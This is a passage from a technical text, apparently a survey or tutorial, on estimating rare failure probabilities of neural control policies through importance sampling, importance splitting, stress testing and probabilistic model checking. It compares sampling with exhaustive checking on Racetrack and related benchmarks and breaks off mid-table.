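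Limiting the weights makes a sound interval possible, but it can be wide. With weights up to 10, the second term of the Bernstein interval from the section on stopping is about $95/n$ at 95% confidence, so the interval's half-width stays above $10^{-5}$ until about 10 million runs. Sampling from the mixture also doesn't uncover B any sooner, since only about 100 of every 1,000 runs come from the original simulation.

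### Learning where failures occur

Analysts can have a program learn the altered simulation. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) did this in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* for a driving policy that uses deep learning to steer from sensor data. They simulated motorway traffic and scored each run by its shortest time to collision, the time until the car would hit another vehicle. They counted a run as dangerous if this score fell below a threshold.

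They used the *cross-entropy method*, which works in rounds. The program simulates a batch of runs and finds the score that separates the most dangerous runs, typically the worst 1 to 20%, from the rest. It then shifts the traffic distribution towards the conditions in those dangerous runs and simulates a new batch. The runs become more dangerous each round, until many of them cross the threshold of interest. A final batch, weighted by likelihood ratios, gives the estimate.

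The method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain simulation. This gain is modest compared with the gain on the icy bend, where one parameter controlled the outcome. O'Kelly and colleagues had to alter the start positions and speeds of other vehicles and the behaviour of their drivers, which they modelled with neural networks trained on recordings of real traffic. The estimated probability also depends on how accurately this model represents real traffic.

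*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) applied importance sampling to learned robot policies. In one test, a simulated four-legged robot crossed bumps and hollows, and a run failed if the robot fell, hit something hard, got stuck or ran out of time. The failure probability was about 0.00036, so plain simulation would take about 280,000 runs to produce 100 failures.

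A small network, trained on earlier runs, scored 10,000 possible bumps by how dangerous each would be for the robot at that moment. If the highest score was above a threshold, the simulator favoured dangerous bumps but still sampled uniformly 1% of the time. He and colleagues simulated about 120,000 runs this way for each policy. In paired runs of the original and an improved policy, the improved policy succeeded 681 times where the original failed. Plain simulation would have produced about 43 failures of the original policy. The improved policy's estimated failure probability was 0.000147.

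The 1% share of uniform sampling limits the weight for one step to 100, but the product over several steps can be much larger. He and colleagues computed their confidence intervals with a *bootstrap*, which repeatedly resamples the observed runs at random and recalculates the estimate. A bootstrap can only reuse observed failures, so its interval doesn't account for an unseen failure mode. The same risk network also selected the training scenarios and determined when the improved policy took over from the original. If the network wrongly rates a situation as harmless, training may include too little of it, the original policy may stay in control, and the evaluation may sample it less often than plain simulation would.

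He and colleagues also tested a physical robot arm in 50 weighted runs. Importance sampling can make a small number of real trials more informative about failures, but the weights here were so uneven that the effective sample size was 12.44.

Several recent methods try to make learned sampling more reliable. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) notes that estimates become less stable when failures occur in several separate regions. Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures*, therefore first search for the failure regions and then fit a combination of bell curves to them. They constrain the curves so that the estimate has finite variance. Without this constraint, the variance can be infinite even if the altered simulation covers every failure region. They add that finite variance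 does not guarantee a stable result from a limited number of runs.

Arief and colleagues instead estimate an upper bound on $p$. They train a neural network to outline a region that contains every failure, then estimate the probability of that region by importance sampling. If the region is too large, the bound is high but still correct. They guarantee that no failure lies outside the region by assuming, roughly, that making a failing scenario more extreme in any respect never makes it safe.

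This assumption is plausible for many physical systems but doubtful for some learned policies. Near the start of Barto-big, for example, a more slippery road helped the Racetrack network. An analyst should test the assumption on ordinary runs before relying on it.

### Importance splitting

*Importance splitting* leaves the probabilities unchanged and copies promising runs instead. It needs a score that measures how close a run is to failure, such as the time to collision, and a series of levels that a run must pass before it fails:

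1. Simulate 1,000 runs from the start. Stop each when it passes the first level or ends, and save the states of those that pass.
2. Start 1,000 new runs from randomly chosen saved states, with new random numbers, and continue until they pass the second level or end.
3. Repeat this for each level, the last of which is the failure itself.
4. Multiply the fractions of runs that passed each level.

This works because a run has to pass every level in order to fail, so $p$ is the product of the conditional probabilities $p_1 p_2 \cdots p_m$. If each of six levels has conditional probability 0.1, then $p = 10^{-6}$. Each fraction comes from 1,000 runs, and the squares of their relative errors approximately add up:

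$$\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{6}\frac{1-p_i}{1000\,p_i}} \;=\; \sqrt{6 \times \frac{0.9}{100}} \;\approx\; 0.23 .$$

The relative error is about 23% after 6,000 partial runs. Plain simulation would need roughly 18 million runs for the same accuracy. The formula applies when all states saved at a level are equally likely to lead to the next level. If a few are much more likely to do so, many later runs descend from those few and the true error is larger.

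Copying a run helps only if the copies can turn out differently. On Racetrack, any acceleration may fail, so two cars that start from the same saved state soon separate. But if a robot's start pose is random while the simulator and the policy are deterministic, each copy repeats the original run exactly, and 1,000 copies are no more informative than one. Copying also doesn't help if a single early event decides the outcome. If that event has probability $10^{-6}$, the first stage needs about as many runs to produce it as plain simulation does. A variant for such cases, *subset simulation*, makes small changes to the random inputs of promising runs, including the start pose, instead of restarting the runs halfway.

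The second requirement is a score that shows how close each run came to failing. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato et al., 2018) explains that subset simulation and the cross-entropy method both break down if the only signal is whether a run failed. All the successful runs then have the same score, so the program cannot select the ones that came closest to failing and develop them further. This is a realistic problem for neural policies. A network might drive safely in the middle of the road and then respond to one unusual input by steering into a wall. The distance to the wall would give no warning before the car turned towards it.

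A misleading score is worse than no score because the method still produces an estimate. Suppose most near misses happen when the car drives slowly along a wall, but half of the crashes begin at high speed on an open stretch. If the first levels measure distance to the wall, almost all the saved states may come from the slow runs. The estimate can then miss the fast crashes, just as the altered simulation never produced B.

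### Searching for failures

A developer who wants to repair a policy needs examples of failures more than a precise estimate of their probability. A search for failures can choose any start state or sequence of disturbances, and it doesn't have to preserve the original probabilities or correct for changing them.

Uesato and colleagues used earlier, weaker versions of a policy to guide the search for failures. The final policy fails so rarely that it provides almost no examples to learn from, but the earlier versions failed often. The researchers used data already collected during training to train a network that predicts the probability of failure from the starting conditions, then tested the final policy where the predicted risk was highest. Finding a failure took 198 times fewer runs than plain simulation in a driving task and 3,100 times fewer for a simulated humanoid.

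They also used the predictor to build an altered simulation for importance sampling, which gives an unbiased estimate under the usual condition that every possible failure can occur in the altered simulation. The approach relies on the final policy failing in much the same situations as the weaker ones. But further training can make a policy worse in some places, as it did near the start of Barto-big, and a predictor trained on earlier copies might have rated those cells as fairly safe.

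*Adaptive stress testing* searches for the most likely sequence of disturbances that leads to a failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) treats this search as a reinforcement learning problem in which the learner controls the environment instead of the vehicle. At each step, the learner chooses a disturbance, such as a change of course by another aircraft, and receives the logarithm of that disturbance's probability as its reward. These rewards add up to the logarithm of the whole sequence's probability, so a higher total means a more likely sequence. A run that ends without a failure incurs a large penalty, which grows with the run's distance from failure. The search therefore needs a way to measure that distance, as importance splitting does.

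Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system that is not a neural policy. They searched for near mid-air collisions and found them in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and 25 of 100 encounters between three. When a search found none, they could not tell whether none was possible or the search had missed one.

Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied the method to a neural network that steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images. The network had learned from labelled images, not by reinforcement. In 400 random simulations without disturbances, the aircraft was never more than about a metre from the centre of the taxiway after 20 seconds. The researchers then let the search disturb the images. A verification tool computed the pixel changes that would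 alter the steering most, and the search chose their size and direction at each step. A failure meant straying more than 10 metres from the centre:

| Largest change per pixel (scale 0 to 1) | Failure found? | Steps until failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.020 | No | – |
| 0.027 | No | – |
| 0.028 | Yes | 26 |
| 0.035 | Yes | 21 |
| 0.040 | Yes | 11 |

These rows are for searches with two possible disturbances per step. Changes of less than 3% of the brightness range were enough to steer the aircraft off the taxiway. The 400 successful runs had no such disturbances, so the two results are consistent. Those runs show with 95% confidence only that the failure probability without disturbances is below 0.75%.

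It's harder to judge how likely these failures are. The search assigned each disturbance a probability based only on its size, even though the verification tool had picked the worst pattern of that size. Dirt or reflections on a real taxiway would rarely match that pattern. The result is good evidence that the network is sensitive to small input changes, but it does not give a failure probability for ordinary conditions.

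In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) report that adaptive stress testing often rediscovers the same type of failure or finds crashes that no driver could have avoided. They added knowledge about driving to the reward and found a wider range of failures. If the model is small enough, the analyst can also check each failure against the best achievable policy, as in the Racetrack stress test, and set aside those that no policy could avoid.

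Tappler and colleagues (2022), in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, used another kind of search to test networks that play Super Mario Bros. Their program first solves a level by trying actions one after another and going back whenever the character dies. The states just before such dead ends are dangerous but still survivable. The program then replays the solution up to one of these states and hands control to the network for 40 steps. It repeats each test 10 times because the outcome can vary.

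A network with a large set of possible moves died in about 38% of the basic tests, and one that could only run and jump to the right died in about 10%. Testing states slightly before and after the dangerous ones revealed failures that the basic tests had missed. The whole search took minutes on a laptop, while training had taken days on a cluster. The search picked the test states, and the first network might rarely reach them on its own, so the 38% is not its chance of dying in a normal game.

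Other searches use genetic algorithms, which Mazouni and colleagues describe in their review. These algorithms keep the most promising test cases, combine and mutate them, and run the policy on the results. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) instead trains a model to predict the failure probability for each start situation and updates it as test results arrive. The updates could help when the final policy fails differently from the policies used to train the predictor.

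*Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) describes a search for failures of a driving policy that performs stunts such as a J-turn, a fast turn out of reverse. The search begins at the extremes of the test conditions, such as the highest reverse speed, where physical failures tend to occur, and then explores the rest. The researchers also ran each of the 1,152 combinations on their test grid once, so they could check the search against complete results. Developers of search methods can use such small problems to measure how many failures a search misses, which is impossible when a task is too large to test completely.

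### What a search or an estimate can guarantee

The share of searches that find a failure can be very different from the failure probability. In tests of ACAS X, the search found a near collision in 18% of encounters between two aircraft. Lee and colleagues also cite a plain simulation of almost 6 million encounters, in which a later version of the system had a near-collision probability of 0.017%. The versions and the selection of encounters differ, but most of the thousandfold gap arises because the search was designed to cause collisions.

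In a model with discrete random events, the probability of a single failing run is a lower bound on the failure probability. Suppose a search on Racetrack finds a 20-step run that crashes after three failed accelerations at particular steps. The probability of exactly this sequence is $0.2^3 \times 0.8^{17} \approx 0.00018$, so the crash probability from that start is at least 0.00018, which refutes a claim that crashes are rarer than 1 in 10,000. The bound has no sampling error, and adding the probabilities of other crashing sequences raises it.

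This doesn't work with continuous disturbances, such as wind speed, because any exact sequence has probability zero. Lee and colleagues report a probability density of $5.3 \times 10^{-18}$ for one near collision. This density helps rank failures by likelihood, but it is not the probability of a near collision.

For importance sampling, the analyst should finish adjusting the altered simulation before starting the runs for the final estimate, as He and colleagues did. The estimate is then unbiased if every failure remains possible. A sound confidence interval also needs a limit on the weights. At the icy bend, every crash requires two slips and so has weight 0.0004, which lets the analyst apply the Clopper–Pearson method to the number of crashes. With 125 crashes in 1,000 altered runs, the 95% interval for the original crash probability is about 0.000042 to 0.000059. This interval is as reliable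 as one from plain simulation because the model contains no other kind of crash.

Without such knowledge, no method can rule out rare failures with only a few runs. Suppose the possible inputs are divided into a million regions, each with probability $10^{-6}$, the policy fails in exactly one of them, and runs in one region give no information about the others. A program that makes 10,000 runs can visit at most 1% of the regions, so whatever rule it follows, it visits some region with probability at most 0.01. To be 95% sure of finding the failure wherever it is, the program needs at least 950,000 runs, about a third of the 3 million that plain simulation needs.

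Larger reductions in the number of runs therefore depend on assumptions about where failures occur, for example that danger rises with speed or that weaker versions of the policy fail in the same places. An analyst who reports a failure probability of $10^{-6}$ from a few thousand weighted runs should state those assumptions next to the number.

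## Sampling compared with exhaustive checking

If a model is small enough, exhaustive checking can compute a crash probability of one in a million without simulating any crashes, by solving equations over all the states that the policy can reach. Sampling needs millions of runs to estimate such a probability, but it also works on models with far too many states to list.

### Building and solving the chain

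For a fixed policy, exhaustive checking requires a formal model of the environment and a network that the checker can query. It has three steps:

1. Put the start state on a list. For each state on the list, ask the network for its action, look up the possible next states in the model, and add any new ones. Continue until no new states appear.
2. Give goal states the value 1. Give the value 0 to states from which the car can no longer reach the goal, such as a crash or a circle that it never leaves.
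3. Solve one equation for each remaining state $s$:

$$x_s = \sum_{s'} T(s,\pi(s))(s')\; x_{s'} .$$

The solution $x_s$ is the probability of reaching the goal from $s$. If the driver at the icy bend brakes when fast and holds speed when slow, then on the second stretch a slow car has the value 1 and a fast car has $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.9$. The value at the start is $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.98$. The same calculation also gives the probabilities for two other start states.

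Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022) automated these steps in COOL-MC, a tool in which the model checker Storm calls the network while it builds the model. COOL-MC always follows the network's most likely action. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* extends the method to policies that draw their actions at random. It follows every action with a positive probability and weights the transitions accordingly:

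$$T_\pi(s)(s') = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\; T(s,a)(s') .$$

The paper checked trained networks on three small games. In Freeway, a chicken crosses a busy road. In Crazy Climber, a player climbs a wall while objects fall. In Avoidance, an agent dodges two moving obstacles on a grid. Each entry below gives the number of states, the computed probability and the time:

| Probability checked | Most likely action | Actions drawn at random | Full MDP, no policy |
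|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: crossing safely | 123 states, 0.7, 2.5 s | 496 states, 0.7, 11 s | 496 states, 1.0, 0.06 s |
| Crazy Climber: collision | 8,192 states, 0.0, 146 s | 40,960 states, 1.0, 1,313 s | 40,960 states, 1.0, 0.4 s |
| Avoidance: collision within 100 steps | 625 states, 0.84, 1.5 s | 15,625 states, 0.84, 1,325 s | 15,625 states, 1.0, 2.0 s |

The last column describes what is possible under some policy, so its values are only bounds for the trained network. Nearly all of the time went into building the chain, which includes the network calls, and very little into solving the equations. For Avoidance, Storm took 2 seconds for the full MDP but 22 minutes for the same number of states with the network attached.

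In Crazy Climber, the same network has a collision probability of 0 if it always takes its most likely action and 1 if it samples its actions. The second result is probably 1 because the property has no step limit. A policy that samples will occasionally make a bad move, and if the game has no other end, even a tiny risk at each step makes an eventual collision certain. The result doesn't show how long the climber survives, so a step-bounded property would be more informative.

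### Chain size and MDP size

In Avoidance, the chain for the most likely action has 25 times fewer states than the MDP, apparently because the agent never leaves its cell. There are $25^3 = 15{,}625$ ways to place an agent and two obstacles on 25 cells, and $25^2 = 625$ ways to place the obstacles alone.

A fixed policy usually visits only some of the MDP's states. A Racetrack network that always brakes before a bend never enters it at full speed, so the induced Markov chain leaves out those combinations of position and velocity. Exhaustive checking only has to cover this chain, so judging whether it is feasible by the size of the MDP makes sampling look better than it should. The chain can still be as large as the MDP if the policy is stochastic, as the table shows.

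Fixing the policy removes most of the transitions, even if the policy reaches every state. In Racetrack, each state has up to 18 transitions because there are nine accelerations with two outcomes each, while a network that picks one acceleration leaves two. With 150 million states and 12 bytes per transition, storing the transitions takes about 32 gigabytes for the MDP and 3.6 gigabytes for the Markov chain.

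In the stress test on the original Barto-big map, the exhaustive checker mcsta solved the full MDP. Sampling demonstrated the method there, but an exhaustive check of the network would also have been feasible, because the Markov chain produced by a network without memory can't have more states than the MDP.

Counting network calls gives a rough comparison of the computation each method needs. Exhaustive checking needs one call per state of the chain, while sampling needs one per step, so $n$ runs with an average length of $L$ need $nL$ calls. For example, 9,701 runs of 50 steps need about 485,000 calls, so exhaustive checking needs fewer calls if the chain has fewer states than that.

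### The Racetrack scaling study

In their 2022 study, Gros and colleagues tested how well sampling works on larger models. They refined Barto-big by replacing each cell with $N \times N$ smaller ones, for $N$ from 1 to 5. The largest map measures 150 by 165 cells, and its MDP has almost 150 million states. For each size, they trained five networks, all with similar returns, and estimated the probability of reaching the goal from each cell of the track to within 0.01 at 95% confidence.

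The number of runs per start cell barely rose with map size. This agrees with the formulas for the number of runs, which don't contain the number of states. Differences between the five networks affected the number of runs more than map size did. The time per cell grew linearly with map size, mainly because the runs became longer.

Covering the whole map took much more computing time. At $N = 5$ there are 25 times as many cells as at $N = 1$, and each takes longer to check. The study used 158,377 processing hours in total, including experiments with less trained networks, or about 18 years on a single processor. The checks are independent, so Gros and colleagues could spread them over five virtual machines with eight processors each.

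These results are good evidence that sampling scales well for one start state or a single distribution of start states. They don't show that it beats exhaustive checking on a full heat map, because the study reports no exhaustive check of the same chains. A rough calculation suggests that exhaustive checking would need fewer network calls. If 15,000 cells of the largest map are track, and each needs 9,701 runs of 50 steps, sampling takes about 7 billion calls. An exhaustive check takes at most 150 million, one for each state of the MDP, and gives the answer for every cell and every velocity. Even if most cells need only 750 runs because the policy nearly always succeeds, sampling still takes almost four times as many calls. However, an exhaustive check needs enough memory to store the chain, and sampling doesn't.

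### Why half-trained policies take longest

Gros and colleagues also checked copies of the networks saved during training, after 5,000 to 25,000 episodes on the original map and 30,000 to 45,000 on the map with $N = 2$. The time per check rose and then fell as training progressed, which they call an easy-hard-easy pattern.

The pattern arises because the simulator stopped each check once the results were precise enough. With the normal formula, the number of runs needed is

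$$n \approx \frac{1.96^2\; p(1-p)}{\varepsilon^2} .$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, checking a poor policy that reaches the goal in 2% of runs takes about 750 runs, the same as for a policy that reaches it in 98%. A policy that reaches it in 50% takes 9,600. Untrained policies also tend to crash quickly, so their runs are short.

The same effect appears within a single map. At $N = 3$, Gros and colleagues compared a good and a bad network cell by cell. Near the start line, the bad network almost never reached the goal, so checking it was faster. In the first bend, it sometimes reached the goal and sometimes crashed, and some checks took more than 10 times as long as for the good network. The formula gives a ratio of about 13 for goal probabilities of 0.5 and 0.98.

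A network's average return is a poor predictor of how hard the network is to check. Networks with about half of the maximum return took roughly as long to check as fully trained ones, though their times varied more. Gros and colleagues conclude that the phase in which checking is hard is short and only loosely related to the return.

If the analyst fixes the number of runs in advance, the pattern in the run counts disappears. Clopper–Pearson uses 9,701 runs at every stage of training, so the time depends only on how long the runs are. Two-stage sampling gives a valid guarantee and keeps much of the saving in runs at both ends of training.

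### A hand-coded controller and the cost of network calls

Gros and colleagues tested whether a neural policy is harder to check than a conventional program by running the same check on the hand-written Racetrack controller that also appears in Klauck's maps. The controller needed more runs than the trained network because it drove more riskily, which made its results vary more.

This is a single controller, and the difference again depends on the stopping rule, since a fixed number of runs would have been the same for both policies. Still, the comparison shows that a neural network doesn't in itself increase the number of runs, because the simulator records only how often the policy succeeds.

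The network can still slow each run. Gros and colleagues describe the overhead of a few milliseconds per call as negligible in their study, but it might not be for a larger network. At 1 millisecond per call, the 485,000 calls in the earlier example take 8 minutes, and at 100 milliseconds they would take more than 13 hours. A larger network would slow exhaustive checking in the same way, since exhaustive checking makes the same kind of call.

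### What each result guarantees

Suppose both methods give 0.97 for a policy's goal probability. The sampling result is an estimate with a 95% confidence interval of, say, 0.96 to 0.98, while the exhaustive result is the exact goal probability in the model, apart from numerical error. Repeating the exhaustive check gives the same number, and an analyst who checks 400 start states this way doesn't need to correct for the number of checks.

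The difference between sampling and exhaustive checking matters most for small probabilities. To show by sampling that a crash probability is below $10^{-7}$, the analyst needs about 30 million runs without a crash, or a rare-event method that makes additional assumptions. In exhaustive checking, the number of equations doesn't depend on how rare the crash is, but the analyst has to set the numerical precision to suit the probability being checked. If the checker guarantees only an absolute error of $10^{-6}$, it can't distinguish a crash probability of $10^{-7}$ from one of $10^{-9}$.

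Exhaustive checking also handles properties without a time limit directly, because the checker finds the traps in step 2 by searching the chain. A simulator has to either stop each run at a step limit or store visited states to recognise a trap.

### Numerical errors in exhaustive checking

For large chains, checkers often solve the equations by *value iteration*. They set all unknown values to 0, insert them into the right-hand sides to get new values, and repeat. After $k$ rounds, $x_s$ is the probability of reaching the goal within $k$ steps. Many implementations have stopped once the values changed by less than a small threshold in one round. Budde and colleagues point out that this rule can give arbitrarily wrong results.

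For example, a car might circle on a road with almost full grip. At each step, it slides out to the goal with probability $10^{-7}$, slides into a wall with probability $10^{-7}$, and otherwise keeps circling, so it eventually reaches the goal with probability 0.5. The first round of value iteration raises the value from 0 to $10^{-7}$. If the checker stops when the value changes by less than $10^{-6}$, it stops after this round and reports a goal probability of $10^{-7}$.

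Measuring the change relative to the current value delays the error but doesn't remove it. With a relative threshold of $10^{-6}$, the checker stops after about 910,000 rounds with a value of 0.083.

The checker can fix this by computing a second sequence of values that approaches the solution from above, starting at 1 for every state that isn't a trap. The true value lies between the two sequences, so the checker can stop when they are close enough. Such methods exist for many kinds of models, but an analyst should check whether the tool uses one by default.

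Sampling doesn't help much with this car either. With a limit of 10,000 steps, about 99.8% of runs end undecided, so the analyst can conclude only that the goal probability lies between about 0.001 and 0.999. That interval is nearly useless, but its width makes the problem obvious, whereas naive iteration gives a value that looks precise.

### Continuous states and policies with memory

Exhaustive checking requires a finite list of states, but a robot's joint angles and speeds can take infinitely many values. Sampling works without change because it only requires simulating the next step.

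An analyst can round the values to a grid and check the resulting finite model, but the answer then applies to the rounded system. Another approach divides the state space into finitely many regions and computes bounds that cover every state in each region. These bounds give a valid but possibly wide range for the failure probability, and computing them requires analysing the network over whole regions instead of calling it for single states. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* describes existing methods of this kind as scaling poorly to networks with many layers and neurons.

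Policies with memory cause a similar problem, because the chain's states must include the contents of the memory, and a recurrent network may produce new contents at every step. The 2024 method therefore excludes such policies.

In *Digging for Decision Trees*, Budde, D'Argenio and Hartmanns (2024) modelled transport in an open-pit mine, where events happen in continuous time and the aim is to maximise a reward within a deadline. Exhaustive checking was infeasible even for small mines because existing checkers divide time into small steps, which multiplies the work. The researchers instead used sampling and reinforcement learning to look for good strategies.

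### Choices left open in the model

A trained network makes the choices for one car, but the model may leave other choices open, such as what another driver does. If those choices have no probabilities, the model is still a Markov decision process (MDP) even with the network fixed. Exhaustive checking can compute the lowest and highest crash probability over all the ways the open choices could be made.

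Suppose a road crew may or may not grit the second stretch before the icy bend, and brakes always work on gritted road. The first driver's crash probability is then 0 with grit and 0.02 without, and an exhaustive checker reports this range. A simulator needs a rule for the crew's choice. If it picks either option with equal probability, it reports 0.01, a result that relies on an assumption the original problem didn't include.

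*Lightweight strategy sampling* lets a simulator try many different rules. A strategy here is a fixed way of making the open choices. D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling*, describe how it works:

1. Draw a random 32-bit number $\sigma$, which identifies one strategy.
2. Whenever a run reaches a state $s$ with $k$ open options, combine $\sigma$ with the state and apply a hash function, which turns them into a number that looks random. Divide by $k$ and use the remainder to select an option.
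3. Simulate enough runs to estimate the probability under this strategy.
4. Repeat with other values of $\sigma$ and keep the highest or lowest result.

The hash function always gives the same output for the same input, so the strategy makes the same choice whenever the simulation returns to a state. The simulator stores only $\sigma$, not a table of choices, so memory use stays constant even for models with billions of states.

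The analyst must correct for testing many strategies. With 1,000 strategies, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and an overall confidence of 95%, the Okamoto bound requires about 53,000 runs of each. *Smart Sampling for Lightweight Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) reduces the number of runs by giving many strategies a few runs each, discarding the worse ones, and concentrating on the rest. If each strategy would otherwise need $N$ runs, the reduction can exceed a factor of $N/(2+\log_2 N)$, which is about 1,140 for $N = 18{,}445$.

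The main limitation is that sampling gives only a lower limit on the worst-case crash probability. If the search finds a strategy of the other driver that leads to a crash probability of at least 0.1, the worst case is at least 0.1. The limit that matters for safety is the upper one, but the search can't provide it because it may have missed an even worse strategy. D'Argenio and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of sampling with constant memory.

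The search can easily miss bad strategies. Suppose the other driver causes a crash only by choosing one particular acceleration out of nine in each of ten states. A random strategy does this with probability $1/9^{10}$, or about one in 3.5 billion. The 32-bit numbers can identify only about 4.3 billion strategies, so on average slightly more than one of them would cause the crash.

Strategy sampling is still useful when the aim is to find a good strategy and any improvement helps. D'Argenio and colleagues used it to find trade-offs between several objectives, such as cost and success, including on models too large for Storm's multi-objective method.

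### Direct comparisons between the methods

Strategy sampling can also replace training to find a policy. In *The Modest State of Learning, Sampling, and Verifying Strategies*, Hartmanns and Klauck (2022) compared it on Racetrack with exhaustive checking and with deep learning followed by DSMC. All three methods are part of the Modest Toolset. The experiments show trade-offs between them, partly because their aims differ. Learning and strategy sampling look for a good strategy, while exhaustive checking calculates the best achievable probability and produces a strategy as a by-product.

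Strategy sampling is at a disadvantage on Racetrack because good strategies must be rare among random ones, given that choosing accelerations at random almost never gets the car to the goal. Training can find a good policy by improving it step by step, but neither training nor DSMC can measure how far the result is from the optimum. Exhaustive checking can measure that distance, and the stress test on Barto-big relied on this.

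Verification competitions compare tools more directly. Budde and colleagues report that when the rules allow statistical guarantees, sampling tools can "easily beat" exhaustive tools and tools that explore only part of the state space. This is strong evidence for sampling on conventional models, but the models in these competitions don't require a neural network call at every step. The result could differ for small chains with networks that are slow to evaluate, where exhaustive checking makes fewer network calls than sampling.

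Some non-exhaustive tools also avoid sampling error. Klauck developed Modysh, which uses heuristic search to focus on the states relevant to a property. It was competitive with leading model checkers on established benchmarks and outperformed them on very large state spaces. Modysh computes the best or worst value over all policies, so it could extend comparisons like the stress test to larger models.

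### Combining the two

If a model comes in several sizes, the analyst can check a small version exhaustively and use sampling for the large one. Using both methods on the small version also tests the simulator. If the sampling intervals repeatedly exclude the exhaustively computed value, something is wrong with the network's connection, the random seeds or the step limit. However, the result for the small version doesn't carry over to the large one. In the scaling study, each map size had its own networks, and good driving by one network on a coarse grid is little evidence that a different network will drive well on a finer one.

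Another combination is to build the chain until it reaches a size limit. Let $g$ be the probability that a run reaches the goal without leaving the built part, and $u$ the probability that it leaves that part. The true goal probability lies between $g$ and $g + u$, as with runs that are undecided at a step limit. If the first million states give $g = 0.962$ and $u = 0.004$, the range is 0.962 to 0.966, with no sampling error. This works well when most runs stay within a few states, but badly when they spread over the whole state space.

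Exhaustive checking can also replace sampling for the last part of each run. Suppose every crash happens in the final bend, which 30% of runs enter, while the rest reach the goal by a different road. An exhaustive check of the bend gives a crash probability of 0.0001 from every state in which cars enter it. The analyst then only has to estimate how often cars enter the bend. If 9,701 runs give an interval of 0.29 to 0.31 for that probability, the overall crash probability is between 0.000029 and 0.000031. Plain sampling would need about 115 million runs for this precision.

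A simpler improvement is to store the network's action for every state the simulator has visited, so that later runs can look it up instead of calling the network again. Memory use is then no longer constant, but the stored actions can replace most network calls if the runs keep returning to the same states.

If the environment is a program that doesn't reveal its transition probabilities, an analyst can estimate them from samples and then solve the equations for the estimated model. Budde and colleagues note that the memory required grows with the square of the number of states, so this approach suits only small models.

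### Choosing a method

Exhaustive checking is easiest to justify when the model is small and failures are rare or the start state is unknown. Checking a chain like the one for Crazy Climber, which has 40,960 states, takes about 22 minutes and covers every state. Sampling would need 30 million runs to rule out a failure probability of $10^{-7}$ from just one of those states.

The case for sampling is strongest when the only available environment is a detailed simulator with continuous states and an error of ±0.01 is acceptable. About 9,700 runs are enough, whatever the size of the network or the state space. Replacing the simulator with a finite model would remove the sampling error but could introduce a larger one. The Freeway model, for example, has fewer pixels than the original game and keeps the chicken in the middle column. The probability of 0.7 is exact for that simplified game, but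 a sampled estimate from the original might be more useful to someone who cares about the real game.

An analyst can decide between the methods as follows:

1. If there is no formal model, the states are continuous, or the policy has memory, use sampling.
2. If the model leaves choices open and the claim concerns the worst case, use exhaustive checking. If the model is too large, assign probabilities to the open choices, use sampling, and state them with the result.
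3. Otherwise, start building the chain, with a limit of about $nL$ states, the number of network calls that sampling would need. For a map of many start states, multiply this limit by the number of starts, as far as memory allows.
4. If the chain is complete before the limit, solve the equations with a method that bounds the numerical error.
5. If it isn't, compute $g$ and $u$ for the part already built. If $u$ is small enough for the claim, report the range from $g$ to $g + u$.
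6. If $u$ is too large, use sampling from the start states that matter most. For failure probabilities below about 1 in 10,000, consider a rare-event method or an exhaustive check of the region where the failures happen.

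## Using the check during training

A check after training can reveal a weak region, but the developer then has to retrain the network to fix it. Several methods instead run checks at intervals during training and use the results to choose what the network trains on next. These results are not reliable evidence about the finished policy, which needs its own check.

### Evaluation stages

*DSMC Evaluation Stages* (2023), which extends a conference paper from 2021, describes a training procedure that regularly pauses for DSMC:

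1. Divide the possible start states into regions and choose a representative of each, as for the Racetrack heat maps.
2. Train in the usual way for 10,000 episodes.
3. Pause, freeze the weights, and estimate the goal probability from each representative.
4. Give regions with a low goal probability more weight, train for another 10,000 episodes, and return to step 3.

On Racetrack, training lasts 110,000 episodes and pauses ten times. The estimates have an error bound of 0.05 at 95% confidence. This is coarser than the 0.01 used for heat maps, but acceptable because a wrong estimate here only misdirects some of the training. For the same reason, the estimates need no correction for the number of checks.

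The weights can change where training episodes begin. Let $E(J)$ be the estimate for region $J$ and $\beta(J)$ the usual probability of starting there. The new start probability is proportional to

$$\big(1 - E(J) + 0.2\big)\,\beta(J) .$$

A region from which the car never reaches the goal therefore gets six times as many episodes as one from which it always does (1.2 against 0.2). The 2021 version had no constant such as 0.2. Without it, a region with a perfect score gets no more episodes, and the network can lose its ability to drive there. According to the 2023 paper, the constant made training more stable.

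The weights can instead change which past experience the network learns from. Deep Q-learning saves each step of each episode in a *replay buffer* and draws a random batch of these steps for every update. The replay method draws a step more often if its episode began in a weak region, wherever the step itself took place.

Both methods also work with expected return in place of goal probability. Either way, the estimates only determine which experience the network trains on, and each update still optimizes discounted return. A developer who cares about goal probability can therefore use it in training without making it the reward, which would give the network too little to learn from.

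### Results on Racetrack and MiniGrid

The experiments used the Racetrack map Barto-big and two new ones, Maze and River, which have dead ends where the car must first drive away from the goal. Accelerations failed with probability 0.5 on Barto-big and River, and 0.1 on Maze. In the MiniGrid task, an agent had to get past six randomly moving obstacles.

The paper added evaluation stages to three training algorithms. Besides standard deep Q-learning, these were a *dueling network*, which estimates the value of a state separately from the advantage of each action, and an *actor-critic* method, which learns action probabilities directly. The actor-critic method has no replay buffer, so only the start-state method applies to it. The effects on goal probability were:

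| Task and algorithm | Average over all starts | Hard regions |
|---|---|---|
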